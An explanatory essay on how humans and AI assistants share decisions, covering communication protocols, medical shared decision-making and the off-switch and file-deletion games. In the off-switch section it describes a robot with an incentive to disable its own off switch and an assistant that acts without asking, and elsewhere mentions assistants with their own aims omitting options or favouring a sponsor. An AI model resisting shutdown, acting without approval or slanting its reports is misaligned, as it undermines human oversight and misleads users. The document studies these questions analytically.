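# Joint decisions when the human knows the values and the AI knows the consequences

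## Who knows what, and what counts as a good joint decision

When a person makes a decision with the help of an AI system, each often has only part of the knowledge needed for a good choice. The person knows, at least roughly, what she wants. The system may know far better than she does what each option would lead to, such as how a drug interacts with the ones she already takes or which software package will break her installation. Neither can choose well alone, so the quality of the decision depends on what they tell each other and who makes the final choice. Here, *the human* is the person whose values count, and *the assistant* is the AI system that knows more about consequences, whether or not it shares her goals.

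### Two treatments and one bit

A patient has to choose between treatments A and B. One gives long life and the other gives comfort, and only she knows which she values more. The assistant knows which treatment gives which, but knows nothing about her. All four combinations of her preference and the treatments' effects are equally likely. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| She prizes | Treatment A gives | Right choice |
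|---|---|---|
| long life | long life | A |
| long life | comfort | B |
| comfort | long life | B |
| comfort | comfort | A |

If she chooses without hearing from the assistant, she is right half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5. The payoff is the same if the assistant chooses without hearing from her, because it knows exactly what the treatments do but not what she wants. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can raise the payoff to 1. She can say "comfort" and let the assistant pick, or the assistant can tell her that A gives long life and let her pick. But whoever receives the message has to make the choice. If she says "comfort" and then picks for herself, the expected payoff is still 0.5.

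Some vocabulary is useful here. The *state*, written s, is the set of facts that fix what each option leads to. The human's *values*, written θ, are her private knowledge of how good each outcome would be for her. A *protocol* is a set of rules on who may send which messages, in what order, and who then decides. The yardstick for any protocol is the *pooled-information benchmark*, the payoff she would get if one loyal decision maker knew both the state and her values:

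V = E[ maxₐ u(a; s, θ) ]

Here u is her payoff from action a, and E is the average over all states and values. The maximum is inside the average because this decision maker chooses separately in each case. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for games in which two parties with different private observations and a shared payoff exchange bits before somebody acts. One of its examples is a doctor who consults an AI system and then chooses the treatment herself. For the two treatments, V is 1, and deciding without communicating loses half of it.

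Talking until they agree does not guarantee that the two parties decide well. Suppose they share only their opinions about which treatment is better, and keep their facts and values to themselves. Neither has any reason to favour A or B, so both report no preference. They agree perfectly, but the payoff is still 0.5. Bedaywi and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this. In some games, exchanging k bits would be enough for perfect play, yet the parties agree on the best action at once and get a payoff of only 2 to the power −k/2. For k = 10, that is 1/32 out of a maximum of 1.

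### The order of talk

Suppose there are 100 options, each leading to one of eight possible outcomes. The assistant knows for certain which outcome each option gives, and the human has a ranking of the outcomes. Several protocols reach the benchmark, but some need much more communication than others.

The assistant could describe the result of every option and let the human pick. Naming one of eight outcomes takes 3 bits, so describing the results of all 100 options takes 300. Alternatively, the human could start by sending her ranking of the eight outcomes, which takes 16 bits because there are 40,320 possible rankings. The assistant then finds the highest-ranked outcome that any option delivers and recommends an option that delivers it. The recommendation takes 7 more bits, enough to distinguish 128 options, so the total is at most 23. The shortest of these protocols takes 11 bits. The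 assistant lists which of the eight outcomes are attainable, at one bit each, the human names the one she likes best in 3 bits, and the assistant carries out an option that leads to it.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the human acts in the 23-bit protocol and the assistant acts in the 11-bit one. Bedaywi and colleagues show that changing who acts adds at most the number of bits needed to name an action, which is 7 here. If the assistant acts, the protocol takes 16 bits when the human speaks first and 11 when the assistant does. If the human acts, it takes 23 and 18. In both cases, having the assistant speak first saves 5 bits, because once the human knows what is attainable, she need not state the rest of her ranking.

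Sometimes fewer than 11 bits are enough. If each of the 100 options independently led to one of the eight outcomes, all equally likely, the chance that none led to her favourite would be (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. She could then skip the list and name her favourite in 3 bits. The list is useful when good outcomes are scarce, as they tend to be in medicine.

Engineers have met the same effect in sensor networks. In *Energy Conscious Interactive Communication for Sensor Networks*, Agnihotri and Nuggehalli describe three people who each hear one part of a radio announcement about a match. The first hears which two groups of teams were involved, the second hears which two teams played, and the third hears who won. The first person needs to learn the rest. With 16 groups of 16 teams, their formulas give a total of 20 bits if the other two just report what they heard. If the first person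 can ask them questions, the total is 15 bits when the person who knows the teams goes first, and 14 when the person who knows the winner does.

Finding a short protocol is itself a problem. A rule for sending one bit divides the sender's possible observations into two sets, and in the 100-option example the assistant has 2³⁰⁰ possible observations, so there are far too many rules to try them all. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to the payoff of the best short protocol. The number of bits it uses does not depend on the number of possible observations, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the best protocol. They prove that some such growth is unavoidable for perfect play unless P = NP. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations, which makes it impractical when there are 2³⁰⁰ of them. The short protocol in the example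 comes instead from noticing that options with the same outcome are interchangeable, so only outcomes need to be discussed.

The bit counts also assume that outcomes are certain, that both parties are honest, and that the human has a complete ranking ready to state. Real consultations often break these assumptions. If a treatment offers a 70 percent chance of long life, a ranking alone won't settle whether that is better than certain comfort, so the human must also convey how strongly she prefers one to the other. An assistant with aims of its own could leave an attainable outcome off the list, and she wouldn't know to ask for it. People also often lack a complete ranking, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists incomplete preferences in its title as a requirement for AI safety. The same work treats the burden of communication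 as proportional to the length of the message, so the patient's one bit is worth sending as long as the burden on her is less than the 0.5 it gains.

### Aims, equilibrium and commitment

So far the assistant has wanted whatever is best for her. This is the assumption of *common payoffs*, under which the human and the assistant want exactly the same result, even if one of them does not know what that is. When the assumption fails, economists call the gap between the action the assistant wants and the action best for the human the *bias*, or b. If the right dose for her is 20 milligrams and the assistant wants her to take 25, then b is 5.

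Whether the patient should believe a biased assistant depends on what it would have said in other states, and that depends on how it expects her to react. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. In equilibrium, a biased assistant can usually convey some information, but only coarsely. An equilibrium can also produce a bad decision, even when both players have the same payoffs. Suppose the patient says "comfort" whatever she wants, and the assistant ignores her and always chooses A. Neither can gain by changing alone, because her words have no effect and the assistant learns nothing from them. They get 0.5, but would get 1 if she sent one truthful bit and the assistant acted on it.

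The problem changes if the assistant can *commit*, meaning that it can fix, before it learns the state, how it will turn facts into messages. Otherwise it chooses its message after seeing the facts, and the human has to ask what it stood to gain. In *Bayesian Conversations*, Paes Leme, Schneider and colleagues (2023) study conversations in which both parties hold private information, a designer proposes the whole protocol, and anyone who joins must follow it to the end. In their running example, a sale, a buyer who reveals exactly what the item is worth to him has to pay that amount and gains nothing, so he has good reason to stay vague. They therefore consider only protocols that leave the buyer no worse off than silence would, whatever his valuation and however the conversation goes. When each party has two possible types and the decider has two actions, Paes Leme and colleagues find that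 the best total payoff either can be reached in six messages or can only be approached, ever more closely, through an unending exchange.

### Free information and the lone chooser

Reports on the state differ in quality. Suppose the assistant's report on which treatment gives long life is right three times in four instead of always. Anyone with the perfect report could produce the weaker one by tossing two coins and reversing the report if both land heads. One signal is *more informative* than another if adding noise to the first, without knowing the state, can reproduce the second in every state, but adding noise to the second cannot reproduce the first. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) uses this definition, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. In the early 1950s he proved that noise can turn one signal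 into another exactly when every rational chooser, whatever her values, expects to do at least as well with the first. Many signals cannot be ranked this way. A report on side effects is neither more nor less informative than a report on survival, and which of the two is more useful depends on the patient.

A related result covers the choice between looking and not looking: free information never lowers the expected payoff of a lone rational chooser. It usually carries the name of I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof comes down to one inequality. Write P(s) for the probability of state s, and P(e|s) for the probability of seeing evidence e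 in that state. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(e|s) u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s) P(e|s) u(a, s)

On the left side of the inequality, she sees the evidence before choosing the best action, while on the right she chooses one action without seeing it. She could ignore the evidence on the left and take that same action, so the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger unless some single action is best after every possible observation. For a patient who knows what she wants, the report that is right three times in four raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. The theorem concerns what she can expect before seeing the report, which will still mislead her one time in four.

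The proof is simple, but its conditions matter. According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, looking must use up no money, time or opportunities and must not affect the events on which success depends, while the chooser must maximise expected payoff and update her beliefs by the rules of probability. They also give a counterexample. A clock has a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance reveals the position only to within one step on either side. For 60 cents, the chooser can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or the same bet on even. Without looking, both are bad bets, so she buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so she thinks "even" has a 67 percent chance of winning, buys that bet and loses. She bets on even at every odd position and on odd at every even position, so she loses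 60 cents every time she looks first. The counterexample depends on her not knowing exactly what her own evidence is, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. This exception is narrow, but a wider one arises when there are two parties, because an assistant that shares the human's aims may sometimes do best by leaving her with a less informative view.

### Assistance games

Much of the work on AI alignment models the relation between human and assistant as an *assistance game*, in which both receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The model grew out of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person act and infers her goal, assuming that she pursues it as efficiently as she can. The 2016 paper makes the person a player too. At the start,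 only she observes θ, the parameters of the reward. At each step, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for her and a_R for the robot. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to its next state. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without either being instructed to.

Their office supplies example shows why the human may choose differently when a robot is learning from her. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer that she likes them and make 90 more, for a total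 value of 47.84. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she cares about both, it makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the total is 3.16 higher. She does better to make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, so a robot that assumes she is acting as if alone will misread her choice.

In the 2016 model both players see the whole state, so the robot has no private knowledge of consequences to share. Emmons and colleagues study a version in which each side has its own observations. The two still share a reward and only the human knows θ, but the assistant may now know things about the world that she does not, and its actions can change what she observes. They also define variants with an added channel from human to assistant, from assistant to human, or both ways, that can carry everything the sender has observed. If messages in both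 directions took no time or effort and were perfectly understood, two players with a shared reward could easily reach the benchmark. But Emmons and colleagues point out that communication takes the human time and effort, and that the two sides will not always understand each other.

The situations that economists, doctors and AI researchers have studied differ in four ways. The first is whether the human and the assistant share the same aims. An assistant that gains whenever the patient takes treatment A will report that A gives whatever she wants, so its bit is worth nothing to her. The second is whether the human can tell the assistant what she values. If she can't, an assistant that decides for her has to guess, so she has to choose herself. The third is whether the assistant can commit to a way of reporting before it knows the facts. If it can't, she has to work out what it stood to gain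 from each message. The fourth is who decides. In the two-treatment example, the same honest bit from the patient is worth 0.5 if the assistant acts on it, and nothing if she makes the choice herself.

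## How doctors and patients share decisions

Doctors and patients have long faced the same problem, with the doctor in the AI's role and the patient in the human's. Medicine is the best-studied case. Researchers have run more than two hundred randomised trials of tools that help patients choose, and judges have had to rule on which facts doctors must tell patients.

### Three protocols

Under the oldest protocol, *paternalism*, the patient describes her symptoms, and the doctor picks a treatment and tells her whatever is likely to make her consent. The doctor doesn't ask about her values, assuming that everybody agrees on what is good for a patient and that a trained doctor can see it. Under *informed choice*, the doctor describes the options and their risks, and the patient decides alone. She doesn't need to tell the doctor her values, because she applies them herself.

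Many people were already recommending *shared decision-making* when Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) complained, in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, that nobody had defined it properly. They proposed four features: at least two people take part, the doctor and the patient; both share information; both work towards a consensus on the preferred treatment; and they agree on a treatment. Charles and her colleagues had in mind life-threatening illnesses with several possible treatments and a good deal of uncertainty about each.

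| Protocol | Doctor tells patient | Patient tells doctor | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | facts that favour the doctor's choice | her symptoms | the doctor |
| Informed choice | options, benefits and risks | nothing about her values | the patient |
| Shared decision-making | options, benefits, risks and the doctor's own view | what matters to her | both, by agreement |

In the two-treatment example, paternalism scores 0.5 and the other two protocols score 1. Informed choice needs only one message, but it works so well only because the doctor has a single fact to report and the patient can't misunderstand it. A real treatment may have dozens of possible effects, and a doctor who has heard what the patient cares about can choose which of them to explain. This exchange matters more than the final consensus, since agreement alone doesn't guarantee a good decision.

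The patient could also state her values and leave the choice to the doctor. Sandman and Munthe (2009) call this the physician as perfect agent and list it among the alternatives to shared decision-making.

A consultation can start under one protocol and finish under another, as Charles, Gafni and Whelan recognised when they revised their scheme in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999). Miron-Shatz and colleagues write in *Shared decision-making in Israel* that most patients want an active part in the decision. Fineberg replied in *From shared decision making to patient-centered decision making* (2012) that the patient's own preference should determine the protocol, even if she wants the doctor to take full responsibility. This seems right, but it means the doctor has to learn something about her values before they can settle on a protocol.

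### How well doctors guess

Paternalism does harm mainly because doctors often can't guess what patients want. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) collected evidence of this in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*. Doctors believed that 71 percent of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent did. Doctors also thought that 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, while 59 percent of those patients said they did.

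These are errors about groups, but a doctor who is right about the group can still be wrong about an individual patient. A doctor who knew the 7 percent figure could assume that a new patient doesn't prioritize keeping her breast, and would be right 93 times in 100. The 59 percent figure is much less useful, because a doctor who assumed that every patient prioritized a long life would be wrong 41 times in 100. Doctors therefore need to ask patients what matters most to them.

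Mulley and colleagues want health services to collect such figures so that a doctor can start from a provisional guess and correct it in conversation. They call the result a *preference diagnosis*, an inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed, which can differ from what she asks for when she arrives. In an American study of a procedure that widens narrowed heart arteries, nearly 90 percent of patients with stable disease believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it wouldn't. When one of these patients asks for the procedure, the doctor learns very little about her values.

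Wrong guesses also tend to go unnoticed. Mulley and colleagues compare two women who have unnecessary breast surgery. The first has surgery because the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. She never had cancer, and the hospital opens an inquiry. The second, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer and accepts surgery on her doctor's advice. She then talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, and wishes she had done the same, but she tries to move on and nobody investigates. A doctor who never hears about such mistakes is unlikely to guess better next time, and the same would be true of an AI assistant whose users don't know about the options they missed.

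### Trials of decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the benefits and harms of each option and helps the patient work out which matter most to her. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 randomised trials, which covered 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. The review is the latest in a series from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

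| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 | high |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | high |
| Patient passive, clinician in control | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | high |
| Indecision about own values (0 to 100) | 7.9 points lower | 55 | high |
| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | moderate |
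| Regret (0 to 100) | no clear difference | 22 | high |

The figure for matching choices means that about one extra patient makes a matching choice for every six who use an aid. This outcome is the closest to a good joint decision, but the reviewers are less sure of it than of the others. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, attributes their lower confidence to the small share of trials that reported the outcome (21 out of 209). Consultations lasted only a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used the aid together, and no longer when the patient used it beforehand.

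In the previous edition, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that decision aids reduced the number of people choosing major elective surgery by 14 percent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The aids also reduced the number choosing a blood test for prostate cancer by 12 percent. The number starting new diabetes medicines rose by 65 percent, but that figure comes from only four trials with 447 people. For most other tests and screening programmes, the aids made no difference.

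The effect on surgery looks weaker than it once did. The 2014 edition found 21 percent fewer operations. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) pooled 58 trials and found only 3 percent fewer, with a margin of error from 10 percent fewer to 4 percent more. The effect varied with the type of surgery.

The change in the number of patients who choose an operation is a poor guide to whether their decisions improved. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients choose an operation. Twenty of them would have refused it if they had understood it, and 20 of the other 50 would have wanted it. A perfect decision aid would change 40 decisions, but 50 patients would still choose the operation. To tell whether decisions improved, researchers have to find out what each patient wanted.

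### What counts as a match

Trials usually judge whether a patient's choice was informed with the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice. As *Applying the theory of planned behaviour to multiple sclerosis patients' decisions* explains, researchers class each person's knowledge as good or poor, their attitude to the treatment or test as positive or negative, and their choice as taking it or not. Two of the eight combinations count as informed choices, because the person must have good knowledge and either like the option and take it or dislike it and decline. A choice that fits the person's attitude is still classed as uninformed if their knowledge is poor.

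An aid can therefore raise the score without changing a single choice. Suppose that 60 percent of people act in line with their attitude, with or without an aid, and that the aid raises the share with good knowledge from 40 to 70 percent. If knowledge and consistency are unrelated, the share of informed choices rises from 24 to 42 percent, a ratio of 1.75, the same as in the Cochrane review. This example is invented, and the real trials may have gone differently, but the pooled ratio alone can't rule out this explanation. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* describes a trial that measured consistency with personal values directly. Consistency was 94.2 percent with the aid and 92.7 percent without, so there was very little room for improvement.

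Another weakness of the measure is that it covers attitudes to an option, not to its outcomes. Reder and Kolip (2017) drew a sample of 7,400 women aged 50 in Germany for *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* and combined knowledge, attitude, and intention or uptake in this way. A woman's attitude to a mammogram mixes what she values with what she believes the mammogram will do. If the belief is wrong, her choice can match her attitude and still go against her values. The knowledge test should catch some of these cases, but somebody has to decide which questions to include and what score is good enough.

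Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews of measures of informed choice and found no consensus on how to define or measure it. They rated ten of the reviews at high risk of bias. The trials give good evidence that decision aids teach people about their options, but the evidence that people then choose more in line with their values is weaker than the ratio of 1.75 suggests.

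### Montgomery and the duty to tell

Decision aids are optional, but the law requires doctors to mention certain risks. In 1985 a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, largely let the profession decide which ones. A doctor who didn't mention a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, with Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) giving the leading judgment.

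Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Babies of diabetic mothers tend to be large, and in 9 to 10 percent of these mothers' vaginal births the baby's shoulders can't pass through the pelvis, an emergency called *shoulder dystocia*. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention it. She considered the risk of grave harm to the baby very small, and the judges put the risk of nerve damage to the arm at about 1 in 500, with brain damage or death much rarer still. McLellan also testified that diabetic women who knew about the risk would all ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in mothers' interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but according to McLellan she had not asked "specifically about exact risks". The baby's shoulders got stuck during the birth, he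 lost oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

Kerr and Reed separated two questions that the old rule had treated as one. Identifying a treatment's risks takes medical expertise, but whether to tell the patient about them is not a medical question, because she has the right to decide which risks to run and may do so for non-medical reasons. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make her aware of any *material* risk and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second half of the test comes from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

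The doctor may stay silent about a risk in an emergency, if the patient has made clear that she doesn't want to know, or if telling her would seriously damage her health. But the doctor may not stay silent to prevent a choice that seems unwise, which was close to McLellan's stated reason for staying silent. McLellan's testimony counted against her because, if every woman who knew about the risk would choose differently, patients plainly attach significance to it.

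Kerr and Reed also considered practical objections, such as that consultations are short and that court rulings would be hard to predict. On the first, they pointed out that the profession had long asked doctors, in its own guidance, to have much the same conversation. They conceded that their test was less predictable than the old one, but accepted this as a consequence of protecting patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

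### Which facts are worth mentioning

Medical knowledge alone doesn't tell a doctor which risks are material. A simplified version of Montgomery's decision shows why. Let D be how bad the shoulder emergency would be for a particular woman, and C how bad a planned caesarean would be, each compared with an uneventful birth. If the risk of the emergency is p, a vaginal birth costs her pD on average. She prefers the caesarean when

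pD > C, or equivalently D/C > 1/p

With p at about 0.1, the threshold for D/C is 10. A woman who has never heard of the emergency acts as if p were zero and doesn't ask for a caesarean. Telling her about it changes her choice only if she thinks the emergency is more than ten times as bad as the operation. Whether the fact is worth mentioning therefore depends on both p, which the doctor knows, and D/C, which only the patient knows. For a risk of 1 in 500 the threshold is 500, and some women's D/C would still exceed it if the harm were grave enough. This is why Kerr and Reed refuse to define a material risk by a percentage.

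The doctor can't avoid the problem by mentioning everything, because a patient can't take it all in. Kerr and Reed say that bombarding her with technical information does not fulfil the duty. Patients also differ in what they want to hear. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88 percent wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, while 62 percent wanted the technical details. Waiting for the patient's questions doesn't work either, because she can't ask about a complication she has never heard of. The Scottish trial judge had nevertheless held that Montgomery's general worries did not oblige McLellan to explain the risks, and that only questions about specific risks would have.

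The doctor needs to know the patient's values to choose which facts to give her, and the patient needs some facts before she can tell which of her values are at stake. Doctors can handle this by explaining in stages. In what Mulley and colleagues call "option talk", the doctor lists the options, describes the main benefits and harms of each, and watches how the patient reacts before deciding what to explain next. The legal test is similar. It begins with what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know, then adjusts for what this patient has said or shown.

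The adviser still has to guess which facts belong on the opening list, however. If a fact is left off and nothing the patient says brings it up, she will unknowingly decide without it. The adviser's own leanings can also influence which facts are included. Mulley and colleagues warn that doctors tend to favour the treatment they specialise in. An AI adviser with a commercial sponsor could similarly favour the sponsor's product without saying anything false.

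### Values that form during the conversation

A deeper objection is that the patient may have no settled values for the doctor to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic supported this idea with gambling experiments in the early 1970s. They offered people two bets of similar expected value, a high chance of a small win and a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other when asked what each was worth. No single ranking fits both answers. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. This seems especially likely for a patient judging something she has never experienced, such as chemotherapy or the loss of a breast.

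This is different from being misinformed. Mulley and colleagues cite a study of surgery for benign prostate disease in which 40 percent fewer patients preferred the operation once they knew about the risk of sexual dysfunction. Their values may have stayed the same while their information changed. The people in the gambling experiments had the same facts both times. If the form of a question can change the answer, then θ has no definite value before the conversation starts, and neither does the pooled-information benchmark, which is an average over θ. Whoever asks the questions also has some influence over what the patient ends up wanting.

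Supporters of decision aids can reply that a constructed preference may still be carefully considered. Many aids include *values-clarification* exercises, in which the patient rates the possible outcomes or works through the trade-offs between them. Mulley and colleagues cite a British trial, published by Kennedy and colleagues in 2002, of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding. Of the women who got a decision aid and an interview to clarify their preferences, 38 percent had surgery, compared with 48 percent under usual care. The interview seems to have made the difference, since 48 percent of the women who got the information without the interview also had surgery.

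That result shows that clarifying values can change what people do, and the Cochrane figure on indecision shows that aids leave people feeling clearer about their values. But we can't tell from either whether the exercises uncovered values people already had or created new ones. A woman who formed her preference during the interview would also feel clear afterwards, act on it, and count as a match.

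Regret is a better test, because researchers measure it weeks or months later. If the exercises pushed people into preferences that didn't last, regret should rise. In the trials that Stacey, Lewis and colleagues pooled, regret was 1.2 points lower on the 100-point scale with an aid, with a margin of error from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 points higher. This is some reassurance that aids don't lead people to choices they later reject. But there is no clear sign that regret falls, as it should if aids brought people much closer to what they lastingly want. Regret may also not be sensitive enough to detect the difference. The 78-year-old in Mulley and colleagues' example regretted her surgery only after a friend happened to tell her about hormone therapy.

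## The file deletion game, where a helpful assistant acts without asking

Unlike a doctor, who normally can't operate until the patient agrees, an AI assistant with access to someone's computer can often act first and tell her afterwards. *Deferring* means waiting for the human's approval when the assistant could act at once. In the simplest model of the problem, an assistant with no aims of its own should defer whenever it is unsure what she wants. This result can fail when the assistant also knows things that she doesn't.

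### The off-switch game

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it's switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would leave the switch alone. In their game, the robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Both players want the highest payoff for the human, but only she knows U.

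A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two moves, is therefore

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

This can't be negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts a lone chooser. Her answer tells the robot whether U is above zero. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its user. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, she has a 60 percent chance of saying yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

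The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant becomes surer of her wishes. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, because the assistant mishears her or she isn't honest about what she wants, asking is worth only 40.5 − 41ε, so booking at once is better for any error rate above about 1.2 percent. In a more extreme example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

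Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the human.

### Two versions and two kinds of code

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same moves and the shared payoff, but lets each side see only part of the state. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has code to delete the files that works on just one version, either 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff is 0 if nobody runs the code.

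| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, at a cost of 1.

Suppose the assistant always waits and can only ask whether to run the code, without saying which kind it is. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she says yes. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

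The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. The human still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which she would have refused for fear of a crash. Legacy code still fails on version 2.0, but she would have approved it there anyway. Garber and colleagues find that no other pair of policies does as well without talk. The assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though it shares all the human's aims and she is perfectly rational.

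One truthful bit from either side would be better still. If the assistant says which kind of code it has, she runs it only when it matches her version, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the pooled-information benchmark. The payoff is also 2 if she tells the assistant her version and lets it decide. Acting without asking partly replaces this communication, recovering three quarters of what the pair lose when the assistant always asks without saying which kind of code it has.

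### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation *redundant* if it gives no information about the state beyond what the other player has seen. The pair can reach their best payoff with an assistant that always waits if the assistant's observation is redundant, and with one that never waits if the human's is redundant.

To see why, suppose the less informed player could also see everything the other sees. The pair could do at least as well as before, and since both would see the same things, either could make the choice alone. But the better-informed player could already have made that choice without sharing any information, so the less informed player loses nothing by leaving the choice to the other. This holds as long as the better-informed player knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if neither knows the whole state.

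In the off-switch game, the human can safely take over because the robot has seen nothing that the human hasn't. In the file deletion game, each player has only half of the information needed to decide, so neither can safely take over.

If either side can report everything it knows, the other can make the decision alone. An assistant with at least as many possible messages as possible observations can report exactly what it saw and then always defer, at no loss. If the human can report everything she has seen, including her values, the assistant can make the choice itself. In medicine, the first arrangement is informed choice and the second is the physician as perfect agent. In the file deletion game, one bit in either direction is enough, but an agent that has just read a large codebase would have to send far more to pass on all it knows, and the human would have to read it.

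### A better-informed human who gets fewer questions

The assistant does not necessarily ask more often as the human learns more, even though it can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. Garber and colleagues show this with an example that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Her version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
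| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 2, she approves any code. If it is a 1, the average payoff is negative for either type of code, so she refuses. The assistant does best by asking every time, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now she can see the whole version number. If the assistant asked every time, she would approve on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for a payoff of 7/6. The assistant can raise the payoff to 8/6, or 4/3, by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B. Type A code has a payoff of −2 on version 1.1, but she would have approved it there anyway, so the only change is a +1 on version 1.0. When she could see only the first digit, running type A code without asking would have added the −2 as well as the +1, so it wasn't worth doing.

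Limiting what the assistant sees to make it ask more often can also backfire. In another of their examples, the assistant can offer to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, but may add new ones. If she is a novice, the attempt is worth +2 when there are few bugs, +3 when there are some and +4 when there are many. If she is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 and +2. She knows her own skill and the assistant sees the number of bugs. The assistant does best to go ahead if there are many and ask otherwise, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to ask only when there are few bugs, so it asks less often and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

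In both examples the extra information raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that giving either player a more informative signal never lowers the payoff, as long as both then play their best policies. But better information also changes which cases the players can single out for action, so they may need more or fewer questions to reach the best set of cases.

### The question as a message

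If the assistant's policy is to run legacy code without asking, a human who knows this can infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks. The question gives her one bit of information, even though the assistant says nothing about the code. On version 2.0, she can then say yes knowing that the code will work, whereas before she was accepting an even chance that it would fail.

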